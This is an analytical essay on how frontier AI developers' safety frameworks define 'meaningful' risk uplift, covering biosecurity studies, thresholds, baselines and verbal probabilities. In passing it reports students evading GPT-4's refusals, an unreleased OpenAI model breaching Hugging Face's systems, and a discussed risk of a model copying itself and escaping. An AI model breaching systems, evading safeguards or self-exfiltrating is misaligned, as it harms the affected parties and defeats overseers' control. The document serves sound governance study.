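# Turning "Meaningful Increase in Risk" into Numbers: Threat Modelling for Frontier AI and What It Costs

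## Where the question of a "meaningful increase" comes from

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Many of them publish policies on what they will do if a model becomes able to help someone cause a catastrophe. Under most of these policies, the developer adds stronger protections once a model could give "significant" or "meaningful" help to, for example, a person trying to make a biological weapon. Developers have mostly not specified how much help that is. Threat modelling is one way to work it out. An analyst sets out who could cause which harm, by what steps, and where a model would help. In quantitative threat modelling, the analyst also assigns probabilities and damages to the steps.

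The difficulty came up early, in OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.) OpenAI wanted to know whether its GPT-4 model made it easier to find the information needed to create a biological threat. It recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university course in biology. It randomly assigned half of each group to use only the internet and the other half to use GPT-4 as well. The difference in performance between participants with and without GPT-4 is the model's uplift, which means how much the model improves a person's ability to do a harmful task compared with a stated baseline. Here the baseline was the internet plus what the participants already knew.

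Each participant worked through five written research tasks, one for each stage of making and using a biological weapon. Specialists at the biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific designed the tasks and scored the answers from 1 to 10 without knowing who had used the model. The accuracy score measured whether an answer contained all the key steps, and the completeness score measured whether it contained the tacit detail those steps require. The experts had a research version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions, while the students had the ordinary version, and some of them spent much of their time trying to get around its refusals.

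Experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher on accuracy than experts without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher. On completeness, the gains were 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. None of these differences was statistically significant after OpenAI adjusted for the many comparisons in the study, though it noted that the accuracy difference would have been significant if it had assessed total accuracy alone. With about 25 people in each arm, the study could detect only very large effects.

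OpenAI did not know whether GPT-4 meaningfully increased the risk. It wrote that it was "not yet clear what level of increased information access would actually be dangerous."

A larger sample would not have settled whether the increase was meaningful, because a significance test only assesses whether a gain is likely to be real. A real gain of 0.88 points may or may not bring anyone closer to a working weapon. OpenAI tried to gauge the size of the effect more directly by counting how many participants scored 8 or higher, a threshold it had chosen as concerning. More people reached it with GPT-4 on almost every task, but again the differences were not statistically significant. The threshold was also a judgement, since in principle only a 10 meant that a step had been carried out successfully, and OpenAI reasoned that scores close to 10 should cause concern too.

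Writing an answer is also far from building a weapon, and nobody in the study built anything. OpenAI found that dangerous information was already easier to find online than it had expected, yet bioterrorism has remained rare. It inferred that something else, such as laboratory access or practical expertise, is more likely to be the bottleneck. If that is right, a large gain in information might add very little risk today, and a smaller gain might add more in a few years if laboratory services become easier to buy. OpenAI expected the dangerous level of information gain to shift in this way. It also pointed out that conventional statistics are designed mainly to avoid false alarms, but in a warning system, missing a real danger could do much more harm than a false alarm.

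### From a test result to a safeguard

OpenAI meant the study as a "tripwire", a test whose result would signal the need for caution and further testing. Developers set out what happens after such a signal in their safety frameworks, which are published policies on which model capabilities call for which safeguards. Safeguards include training a model to refuse certain requests, monitoring how people use it, and protecting its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, counted twelve developers with such policies. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, says in its analysis *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the frameworks also served as a foundation for California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

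Choosing safeguards starts before any testing, with a threat model, which is a specific account of who could cause which harm, by what steps, and where the AI model would help. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) commits the company to keeping a threat model for each area it tracks, including biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks. OpenAI tracks an area only if there is a plausible causal path to severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It derives capability thresholds from the threat model. These are described levels of ability at which a developer treats a model as needing stronger safeguards, and OpenAI has two for each area, High and Critical. Its staff then build or adopt tests that indicate when a model may have reached a threshold. An internal group of senior staff recommends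 which safeguards to require, and the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation. OpenAI will not deploy a model at the High level until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and at the Critical level it also requires safeguards during development.

OpenAI went through this chain in public in August 2026, for cyberattacks rather than biology. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that, after a few days of internal evaluations and expert assessments of a forthcoming model, Astra, the company could not rule out the Critical level. It tightened security, paused internal work with Astra that did not meet the new requirements, and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself). On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* linked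 the stronger safeguards both to Astra and to a separate incident in which another unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. By then the company had paused two weeks of training and was holding back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%. On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, the first of the company's models to do so.

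So a finding about a threshold can delay a developer's main work. OpenAI also acted before establishing that Astra was over the threshold, because it could not show that Astra was under it. This is a sensible way to handle uncertainty about a model, but it does not help with uncertainty about where the threshold is. The Critical threshold for cyberattacks is fairly concrete by the standards of these documents. One way for a model to meet it is to find and exploit previously unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, but somebody still has to decide how many systems count as many. The High threshold for cyberattacks is looser. An outside critic called it "pretty vague" in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* and found it very unclear how much assurance the safeguards against misuse would have to provide.

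OpenAI's threshold in biology depends on the word "meaningful", which the company could not define precisely in its 2024 study. Under its April 2025 framework, a model reaches the High level if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats. ("Counterfactual" means help that the person would not have had otherwise.) OpenAI attaches no figure to "meaningful", but it was soon preparing to apply the word. Fortune (2025) reported that in June 2025 OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, expected some successors of its o3 model to reach the High level. OpenAI went ahead without a figure because it wanted to prevent harm. *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* rejects waiting for a biological attack before deciding how strong the safeguards should be. That seems right, and a developer can make a defensible decision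 without a number, but outsiders then have little to check the decision against.

### The wording of the main frameworks

Other developers use similar phrases. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is currently at version 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April 2026, and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* is in its second version. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework, but it still linked to the April 2025 version when it classified Astra. The table gives each framework's main threshold for chemical and biological weapons.

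| Framework | What the model must be able to do | Who receives the help | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | "significantly help" create or obtain, and deploy, weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages" | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree | None given for this threshold |
| OpenAI, version 2, High level | Give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats | "Novice" actors with a basic relevant technical background | Tools available in 2021 |
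| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | Provide uplift "resulting in additional expected harm at severe scale" | Actors with low to medium resources | A world without generative AI |
| Meta, version 2, High level | "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario that could lead to a catastrophic outcome | Varies by scenario, from small low-skilled groups to well-resourced experts | Existing tools, without general-purpose AI |

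Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses "significantly" in its policy to describe both what a model can do and how likely harm is. The threshold is whether a model can "significantly help" someone with a weapon. The matching recommendation for safeguards is that a developer should argue strongly that individuals and small teams "will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm" by using the model or stealing it. The policy contains no rule for converting one measure into the other.

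The consequences of crossing a threshold have changed too. According to GovAI, Anthropic promised in its original 2023 policy to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. Since version 3.0 (February 2026), Anthropic has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which include the thresholds, and it does not commit to following those recommendations unilaterally.

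Anthropic define the threshold for novel weapons in much more detail. A model crosses it if a well-resourced team could use the model to do work that would otherwise require one of a small number of world-leading specialists. According to the footnotes, the team might have millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs, the small number might be in the hundreds, "otherwise" might mean a world with only the best AI models of 2023, and the weapons are those whose effects could match or exceed COVID-19's. This definition improves on an adverb because two people could argue about whether a model meets it and know what they disagree about. But it still describes a capability, without estimating how much more probable an attack becomes when a model has it.

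A sharper description also doesn't settle how to test for it. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. It moved away from fixed tests in October 2024, reasoning that tests chosen in advance might miss new risks or raise the alarm too early. Since then it has relied on an overall argument from the evidence, and it concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

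Google DeepMind has come closest to the language of risk analysis. The threshold in version 2.0 of its framework, from February 2025, was whether a model could "significantly assist" a poorly resourced actor, with a "substantial increase" in that actor's ability to cause mass casualties. Version 3.1 drops "significantly" and "substantial" from the threshold and uses "additional expected harm" as the test. In principle, expected harm can be calculated by multiplying the probability of each possible event by the damage it would do and adding up the results. An analyst who had the probabilities and the damages could say whether a model adds to expected harm.

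Read literally, however, the wording would cover any added risk above zero, as long as the harm is on a severe scale. Google DeepMind sets no minimum, and considers size again later, when it decides whether the risk that remains after safeguards is "acceptable". It acknowledges that such assessments will often involve some subjective analysis. Version 3.1 adds a lower tier for attacks that would do significant but less than severe harm, and the threshold for this tier is again defined by an adjective, as "material risk". An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, judged the update an improvement overall but criticised the company's continued reliance on internal judgement with little external accountability.

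Meta's framework depends even more on the qualifier, because only the word "substantially" separates its High level from moderate or lower. Meta starts from catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent, uses threat modelling to work out scenarios that could lead to them, and tests whether a model has the capabilities each scenario requires. If a model could "substantially contribute" to a scenario, Meta rates it High and will deploy it only with safeguards that bring the risk back down. If a model has relevant capabilities but could not substantially contribute, Meta rates it moderate or lower and requires no specific safeguards for these scenarios.

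### An industry-wide gap

The developers have acknowledged the problem collectively through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the four companies above as well as Amazon and Microsoft. The Forum's brief *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (May 2025) reviewed the biological thresholds of all six and found that they centre on whether a model significantly enables people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats, compared with other available resources. Every threshold describes the uplift as "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and the Forum said developers "must still exercise judgment" about how much uplift is acceptable and how much should trigger action. It added that this subjectivity could make safety standards hard to compare across companies. Because the Forum represents the companies, its review is fairly strong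 evidence that they have no agreed figure that outsiders have overlooked.

The wordings that the Frontier Model Forum collected support this, with one partial exception. Amazon's threshold was "material uplift" that would let a non-expert "reliably" produce and deploy a weapon. Microsoft had three levels. At the lowest, a model gives "some assistance"; at the middle, it gives "meaningful uplift"; and at the highest, it gives either meaningful uplift towards a highly dangerous new threat or help that "significantly lowers the barriers" for a low-skilled person. The order of the levels is clear enough, partly because they also differ in who receives the help and how dangerous the weapon is, but the size of the gaps between them is unclear. The partial exception was Meta, which asked at the time whether small groups would acquire "sufficient" capabilities to succeed at complex laboratory work.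 This sets the bar at success but doesn't specify how often the groups must succeed. Meta's current scenarios keep a version of the phrase, under the general test of substantial contribution.

The Frontier Model Forum explains why companies use capability thresholds by comparing them with two alternatives. A limit on the computing power used in training is easy to measure but tracks danger poorly. A risk threshold, meaning a stated limit on the likelihood and severity of harm, addresses what people care about, but the Forum considers it hard to apply reliably because future risks are so complex and uncertain. Capabilities are easier to measure than risk, and are a better guide to it than computing power.

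Setting thresholds by capability is a reasonable compromise, but it postpones the harder task of estimating risk. A capability matters in these frameworks only because of the harm it might lead to, so a developer that picks a capability level is making a guess about risk, even if nobody writes it down. Two developers could run the same tests on identical models, get the same scores, and still disagree about whether to add safeguards, with no obvious way to settle the matter. The Frontier Model Forum listed how to define "significantly enable" and how test performance translates into risk among the questions still open. OpenAI had faced the same two questions sixteen months earlier with its 0.88 points.

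Replacing "meaningful" with a number therefore raises three questions. Why is it so hard to convert a gain on a test into an increase in the probability of harm? What evidence and modelling would the conversion require? And is it worth doing before developers set their thresholds, given that it takes time and money and may produce a very wide range of estimates?

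## An increase in what, and compared with what

A developer who says a model meaningfully increases risk could be referring to any of at least five quantities. The increase might be in a test score, like the accuracy scores in OpenAI's 2024 study. It might be in the chance that a particular person completes a harmful task, the number of people able to cause the harm, or the probability that the harm happens in a given year. It might also be in expected harm, which depends on both the probability of each possible event and how much damage it would do.

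One model can change these by very different amounts. As an invented example, suppose that 100,000 novices with a basic scientific education would each have a 0.1% chance of building a certain weapon if they tried, and that 10,000 specialists would each have a 50% chance. Each year there is a 10% chance that a novice attempts an attack and a 2% chance that a specialist does. A successful attack by a specialist would kill 10,000 people, and a novice's cruder one would kill 1,000. A new AI model then raises a novice's chance of success to 1% but doesn't help the specialists.

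| Quantity | Without the model | With the model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices' average score on a written test | 40 out of 100 | 50 out of 100 | 1.25 |
| A novice's chance of success | 0.1% | 1% | 10 |
| People who would succeed if they tried | 5,100 | 6,000 | 1.18 |
| Yearly probability of a successful attack | 1.01% | 1.10% | 1.09 |
| Expected deaths per year | 100.1 | 101 | 1.01 |

The novice's chance of success goes up tenfold, but expected deaths rise by less than 1%, because specialists account for nearly all of the danger. If the better odds also led ten times as many novices to attempt an attack, the yearly probability would roughly double, to 2%. A model that does nothing for novices could have the largest effect. If it helped specialists make their weapon twice as deadly, expected deaths would almost double, while the first four rows would stay the same.

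The choice of quantity also affects which safeguards look important. Anthropic reasoned in May 2025 that its threat model for the more basic weapons involves large numbers of people using an unguarded model. A universal jailbreak (a trick that reliably gets past a model's safeguards) is more likely to lead to that than theft of the weights, so the company worried less about the few employees who might be able to steal them. OpenAI uses two of the quantities. Its High threshold in biology is about how much a model helps a novice, but the harm it associates with that threshold is a "significantly increased likelihood and frequency" of terrorist attacks. As the example shows, a large increase in the help a novice gets need not produce a large increase in the likelihood or frequency of attacks.

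### Differences and ratios

A rise from 0.1% to 1% is an increase of 0.9 percentage points, which sounds negligible, and also a tenfold increase, which sounds alarming. Developers rarely specify whether they mean an absolute or a relative increase. Anthropic, for example, recommends that small teams should not become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe, but it is unclear whether a tenfold rise from one in a billion would count. The main exceptions are thresholds for the speed of AI research, which both Anthropic and OpenAI express partly as multiples of an earlier pace.

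*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives a sample threshold under which the likelihood that cybercriminals use an AI system to cause a given amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a set number of percentage points. Stating the limit as a difference makes sense for decisions about harm, since doubling a common danger adds many more victims than doubling a rare one. But it is easy to word a difference ambiguously. The same paper gives the example of a company accepting "a 0.01% increase in the risk" that someone acquires a biological weapon. If the risk started at 1%, this could mean a rise to 1.01% or to 1.0001%, and the first increase is a hundred times the second.

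Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, prefer a ratio, dividing the performance of people who have the model by the performance of people who don't. A ratio of 1 means no uplift, and 5 means people do five times as well. They argue that because the ratio has no units, researchers can use it to compare results across very different tasks. This argument is more convincing for success rates than for scores. On OpenAI's scale from 1 to 10, a gain from 4 to 5 is a ratio of 1.25. If the scorers had numbered the same scale from 0 to 9, the same gain would have been from 3 to 4, a ratio of 1.33.

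Ratios are also unstable when hardly anyone succeeds without the model. If nobody does, the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio as a sign that the model has made an incapable person capable, and would give such a model the highest level of scrutiny. That is reasonable if the true baseline is zero, but a small study can't establish that. If none of 20 unaided participants succeeds, the true success rate could still plausibly be as high as 14%.

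A ratio is useful when an analyst has some idea of how much a model helps but no good estimate of the starting probability. But to work out how many more deaths to expect, the analyst also needs the starting probability.

### What the person would have had anyway

The measured increase also depends on the baseline, meaning what the person could use without the model. If the baseline is no tools at all, almost any reference work will look dangerous. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore advise researchers to give the unaided group search engines and documentation, so that the study does not understate what people can already do. In 2024, OpenAI used internet access as its baseline, which was more realistic than no tools. However, search engines now include answers written by AI, so a group with internet access may also be using AI.

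Another option is to fix the baseline at a date. OpenAI's biological threshold uses the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's footnote on novel weapons uses the best AI models of 2023. The difference matters because GPT-4 came out in 2023. Help from GPT-4 counts as uplift over OpenAI's baseline but is already included in Anthropic's. A model could therefore provide meaningful uplift under one policy and not the other, even if the companies agreed on every test result and on what "meaningful" means.

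Using a world without language models as the baseline is practical because analysts can consult the historical record. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates the risks in that world from case studies, incident reports and the frequency of past events, then adds the effect of AI. This approach suits bioterrorism and cybercrime better than the risk of losing control of an AI system, because that risk has no equivalent in a world without AI.

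Developers can also compare a new model with the tools available today, including competitors' models. Microsoft, for example, considers how much a model adds to current tools, including open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download). *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises this because it makes Microsoft's assessment depend on how much risk other companies tolerate. In 2025, Meta also asked whether a model made possible something that existing tools, including other frontier models, did not, but its current test for the High level leaves general-purpose AI out of the baseline.

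The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes the choice between a fixed historical baseline and a current one as an open question. A fixed baseline is clear and consistent, but a developer that sticks to it may fall behind competitors with weaker safeguards, and real threats change for reasons unrelated to AI. A current baseline accounts for these changes, but it allows what the Forum calls "risk creep". *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a review of developers' policies, found that they did not consistently specify whether the baseline included modern AI.

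### A baseline that moves

To illustrate risk creep, suppose a developer releases five models, each of which makes a certain kind of attack 20% more likely than it was before that release. If the probability starts at 1% a year, it rises to 1.2%, 1.44%, 1.73%, 2.07% and finally 2.49%. The developer considers an increase of 50% meaningful. It compares each model only with the previous one, finds a 20% increase every time, and never adds safeguards, although the attack ends up about 2.5 times as likely as it was at the start. If the developer had compared each model with the original 1%, the third release would have exceeded the 50% threshold.

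Comparing a new model with competitors' models can hide even more of the increase. Suppose two developers take turns making the same five releases. The first developer's second model is the third release overall, so the risk is 1.44 times what it was after that developer's previous model, but only 1.2 times what it was after the competitor's intervening model. A developer that treated a 40% increase as meaningful would therefore miss the change if it compared its new model with the competitor's instead of its own previous one.

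*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could easily lead to exponential growth in risk. In the example, ten releases would multiply the risk by about six. The warning applies most strongly to open-weight models, because a company can withdraw a model it runs on its own servers but can't effectively recall weights people have downloaded. Each open-weight release therefore permanently raises the baseline for the next.

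The example is simplified, since better defences might offset some of the increase, and real models don't add risk in equal steps. But small increases are the hardest to detect, and a study the size of OpenAI's in 2024 would probably miss a 20% increase each time.

A fixed baseline avoids the compounding but gets harder to use over time. Trial participants today may have used chatbots for years, so researchers can't reproduce a 2021 baseline with them. It seems best to keep both comparisons, one with a fixed date to track the total increase in risk and one with today's tools to see what a particular decision would change. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* at least asks developers to state which baseline they use and to be ready to reduce the combined risk if it becomes unacceptable.

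### Absolute and marginal risk

Absolute risk is the total risk a model poses. Marginal risk is the risk it adds beyond what other available systems already pose, although some writers use the term for a difference from any baseline.

The main argument for looking at marginal risk is that it measures what a decision would change. If an attacker could easily switch to an equally useful model, withholding this one prevents very little. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies this reasoning to models with downloadable weights and concludes that a model that only matches cheap and accessible tools adds minimal risk. Marginal risk is also easier to measure. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar case about organisations that replace an existing process with an AI system. The true outcomes are often unknown or too expensive to establish, so the paper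 proposes comparing the AI system with the process it replaces.

However, equally capable models can differ in how much of their capability users can access. A closed model may be able to help with a weapon but refuse to, while an open-weight model with the same ability may have safeguards that users can remove. The open-weight model could then add a great deal of risk without being any more capable.

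The case for measuring absolute risk is that the public is exposed to the total. *Marginal risk is BS*, a forum post, objects to the marginal approach with the example of a laboratory whose poor security gives it a 1% chance of starting a pandemic each month. Another laboratory's equal carelessness would not excuse it. But a marginal analysis, done properly, would not excuse it either, because the second laboratory adds nearly as much risk as the first. One such laboratory has about an 11% chance of starting a pandemic within a year, and two have about a 21% chance between them.

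The objection is stronger when the total is already very high. One case in the discussion of the post has three developers, each independently 80% likely to cause a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is 99.2%, and it falls to 96% if one developer stops. Each can truthfully argue that stopping alone would reduce the chance by only 3.2 percentage points, but if all three continue for that reason, it stays at 99.2%.

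Anthropic had a collective problem of this kind in mind when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. It had previously promised safeguards that would keep the risks from its own models "below acceptable levels", whatever other developers did. It now argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the world could end up less safe. The argument is serious, but it is also convenient for a company that wants to keep building, so the accompanying checks matter.

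Anthropic still gives some attention to absolute risk. Every three to six months, it publishes a report assessing the absolute risk left after safeguards for each threat model. It has promised to acknowledge when that risk is significant, even if its marginal contribution is small. If it judges the industry's total risk to be high and relies partly on a marginal argument to go ahead, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors' and how the comparison affected its decision. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent oversight body, must approve the report. If Anthropic had clear evidence that it was well ahead with a model able to automate AI research, it would delay until it could argue strongly that catastrophic risk was contained.

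### Safeguards that depend on competitors

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a GovAI policy brief by Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), reports that by October 2025 at least six of the thirteen organisations with safety frameworks had referred to risk relative to competitors' models: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. OpenAI's version is among the most explicit. OpenAI may lower its own requirements if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a model at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards. It must announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer, though the second requirement is a weak guarantee if the other developer has almost no protections.

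Williams and colleagues think that comparing a model with some baseline is generally sensible, but they doubt that companies can make this comparison reliably. A company first has to establish that the competitor's model is over the threshold. This is hard even for its own models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards in May 2025 while still working out whether the model needed them. The company then has to establish that the competitor's safeguards are weaker, although competitors keep some of them secret. If it overestimates the competitor's model or underestimates the competitor's safeguards, it may weaken its own protections without good reason.

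Even with perfect information, a developer would have to show that weakening its safeguards leaves the total risk about the same. For deliberate misuse, this requires that attackers know about the riskier model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely. If, for example, only half of would-be attackers know about an obscure, unguarded model and the rest know only a famous one, then removing the famous model's safeguards doubles the number who can get help. Weakening safeguards more clearly adds to the risk of accidents, because harm from bad medical advice, for instance, is likely to grow with the number of people who receive it.

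Regulators in other industries also use comparisons. Under one principle in European transport, a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. But that rule holds newcomers to a standard that others have already met, whereas the AI companies' provisions allow a developer to move towards the least careful of its competitors. Williams and colleagues warn that one company could set off a race to the bottom in this way. They also compare the reasoning to a case in which five asbestos mines employ the same worker in turn, and exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine's operator could argue that the worker would have become ill anyway, but some courts would still hold all five operators liable.

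OpenAI may reduce its safeguards only if doing so does not "meaningfully increase" the overall risk of severe harm, and Anthropic's 2025 policy relied on the increase being "small". Neither company gave a figure, so a developer could use one amount to decide when safeguards are necessary and another to decide when it can relax them.

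## How much is "meaningful": words and numbers in developers' documents

The word "meaningful" can cause three problems. It can be ambiguous, because readers may take it to refer to different quantities, such as a novice's chance of success or the yearly probability of an attack. It can be vague, because readers may agree on the quantity but not on how much of it the word requires. Or its use may rest on an unstated judgement about how much danger is acceptable. Suppose two employees of an AI company agree that a model raises a novice's chance of building a weapon from 0.1% to 0.2%, but only one of them calls this meaningful. They disagree about how much risk the company may impose on other people, which further tests can't settle.

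A developer can fix ambiguity by naming the quantity, vagueness by giving a number or a range, and a hidden judgement by stating the limit it has chosen and explaining who chose it and why. A number alone doesn't fix ambiguity or a hidden judgement. For example, "a 0.01% increase in the risk" has two readings that differ by a factor of 100. A developer that defined "acceptable" as less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe per year would no longer be vague, but it would still owe the public a reason for not choosing a stricter limit.

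### What readers make of "unlikely"

Intelligence agencies had trouble with vague words long before AI companies did. In March 1951, US analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible for the estimate, recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a State Department official asked him what odds the phrase meant. Kent answered about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official, because he and his colleagues had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had approved the wording, and their answers ranged from about 20% to about 80%.

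Kent proposed a table that tied each expression to a range, so that "probable", for example, meant about 75%, give or take 12 points. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments, later adopted a similar table. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, asked 223 people to read sentences from an IPCC report and estimate the probability each one was meant to convey. Their answers often fell outside the panel's definitions, even when they could consult the definitions. Budescu and colleagues repeated the experiment in 24 countries in 2014 and found that people generally read the terms as closer to 50% than the panel intended. Readers came closer to the intended meaning when the numerical range appeared next to the word in the sentence.

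If people read safety documents in the same way, they will tend to overestimate a risk that a developer calls "very unlikely". But the developer can't correct them without first deciding what the phrase means.

Expressing an estimate in words can also lose information the estimator had. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, took 888,328 numerical forecasts from a tournament on world politics and rounded them into bins that matched common verbal expressions, including those recommended to US intelligence analysts. The rounded forecasts were consistently less accurate, and the best forecasters lost the most accuracy. This is good evidence that precise probabilities for messy political events are more than arbitrary detail.

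The tournament is weaker evidence about AI catastrophes, because its questions had answers within months or a few years, so researchers could check who was right and forecasters could learn from their mistakes. Nobody has a track record of forecasting AI-enabled pandemics. An analyst who gives a 0.3% chance of one may have no better grounds for that figure than for 0.1% or 1%. An honest analyst would therefore give a wide range, which is still more informative than an adverb.

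The loss from using words is also likely to be greatest for very small probabilities. In its original 2023 policy, Anthropic played down the danger of a model at its third safety level copying itself and escaping, partly because the model was "unlikely" to be able to persist in the real world. "Unlikely" could mean a chance of 1 in 10, 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000. If the same chance applied independently to each of ten models, the probability that at least one could persist would be 65% at 1 in 10 and 1% at 1 in 1,000.

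The existing verbal scales are too coarse to separate such cases. On the IPCC's scale, "very unlikely" covers everything below 10%, and the lowest term, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything below 1%. The lowest category on the US intelligence analysts' scale is 1% to 5%. These scales work well enough for estimating the chance of a coup or a hot summer. But for an event that could kill a million people, chances of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 would get the same label, even though the first means 1,000 expected deaths and the second means 10.

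### How often developers give numbers

Few developers have put numbers on their thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at the AI risk management non-profit SaferAI, scores twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether a company defines its thresholds quantitatively. Eight of the twelve scored 10% or less on it, which means their frameworks barely acknowledge the point. The paper gives "meaningful uplift" as an example of a term that companies leave undefined.

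The researchers also looked for a risk tolerance, meaning the most risk a company is willing to accept. None of the twelve expressed this as a combination of probability and severity. Some did quantify severity. xAI, which makes the Grok models, referred to events causing more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, and OpenAI's definition of severe harm also included figures. Neither company said what probability of such an event it would consider too high. SaferAI also found no company with a measurable standard for its safeguards, such as a success rate below 1% for attempts to get around a model's protections.

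These scores are limited because SaferAI assessed only what companies had written down. A careful company that wrote little down would score badly, while a precise threshold could score well even if it was far too lax. Scoring also required judgement, and the researchers assessed the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which the company later rewrote. But the finding about numbers doesn't depend much on small differences in score, since a reader can easily check whether a document contains a figure.

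The clearest exception was OpenAI's threshold for AI systems that improve AI. A model reaches it if it brings about a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to o3, in one-fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. Numbers may have appeared here first because developers have plenty of data on how fast their own models improve but no comparable record of biological attacks.

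### From "dramatic acceleration" to double the rate

Anthropic has publicly put a number on a vague term. In March 2025, it added a threshold for models that could cause "dramatic acceleration" in how fast AI systems improve. In February 2026, in version 3.0 of its policy, it described the threshold as compressing two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

That removed much of the vagueness, but Anthropic (2026) explained in its record of changes to the policy that readers could still have taken the phrase to mean either that AI capabilities as a whole were improving twice as fast or that researchers had become twice as productive. Doubling researchers' productivity might speed up progress by much less than double, because they also need computing power and time to run experiments. In version 3.1, in April, Anthropic specified that it meant the improvement in capabilities.

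A footnote in the current policy shows how the calculation works. If a developer uses 3 times as much computing power in a normal year as in the year before, and its algorithms become 3 times as efficient, the combined gain is 9-fold, which Anthropic calls an "effective scaleup". Doubling the rate means making two normal years of progress in one. Because the gains multiply, the result is 9 × 9, or 81-fold, rather than 18-fold.

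Anthropic revised the definition again in July. Suppose progress would have slowed to a 3-fold gain per year without AI's help, but AI tools keep it at 9-fold. A 9-fold gain equals two successive 3-fold gains, so AI has doubled the rate of progress, even though the trend would show no acceleration. Anthropic decided not to count this case, because a steady trend could well continue without speeding up. Progress must now be twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has observed without such help over at least three generations of models. Automated research must also plausibly be a substantial cause. Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

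Even with a number, somebody still has to decide what counts as a "significant" contribution from AI and whether automation is a "substantial" cause. But the number made the remaining problems much easier to find. The definition was specific enough to be wrong, so readers could point out the two meanings of version 3.0 and Anthropic could work through the awkward case of a steady trend, which nobody could have done with the word "dramatic".

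Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), on the risk report that Anthropic published in August, quotes part of Anthropic's reason for choosing a doubling rather than a tripling. Anthropic treats the doubling as a possible early warning. It considers the most acute danger to be a runaway process that produces an effective scaleup of between a thousandfold and ten-billionfold within a year. If normal progress is 9-fold a year, a thousandfold gain is a little over three times the normal rate and a ten-billionfold gain is more than ten times. OpenAI's threshold, at five times the 2024 rate, would fall between them, at about 59,000-fold if progress in 2024 was also 9-fold.

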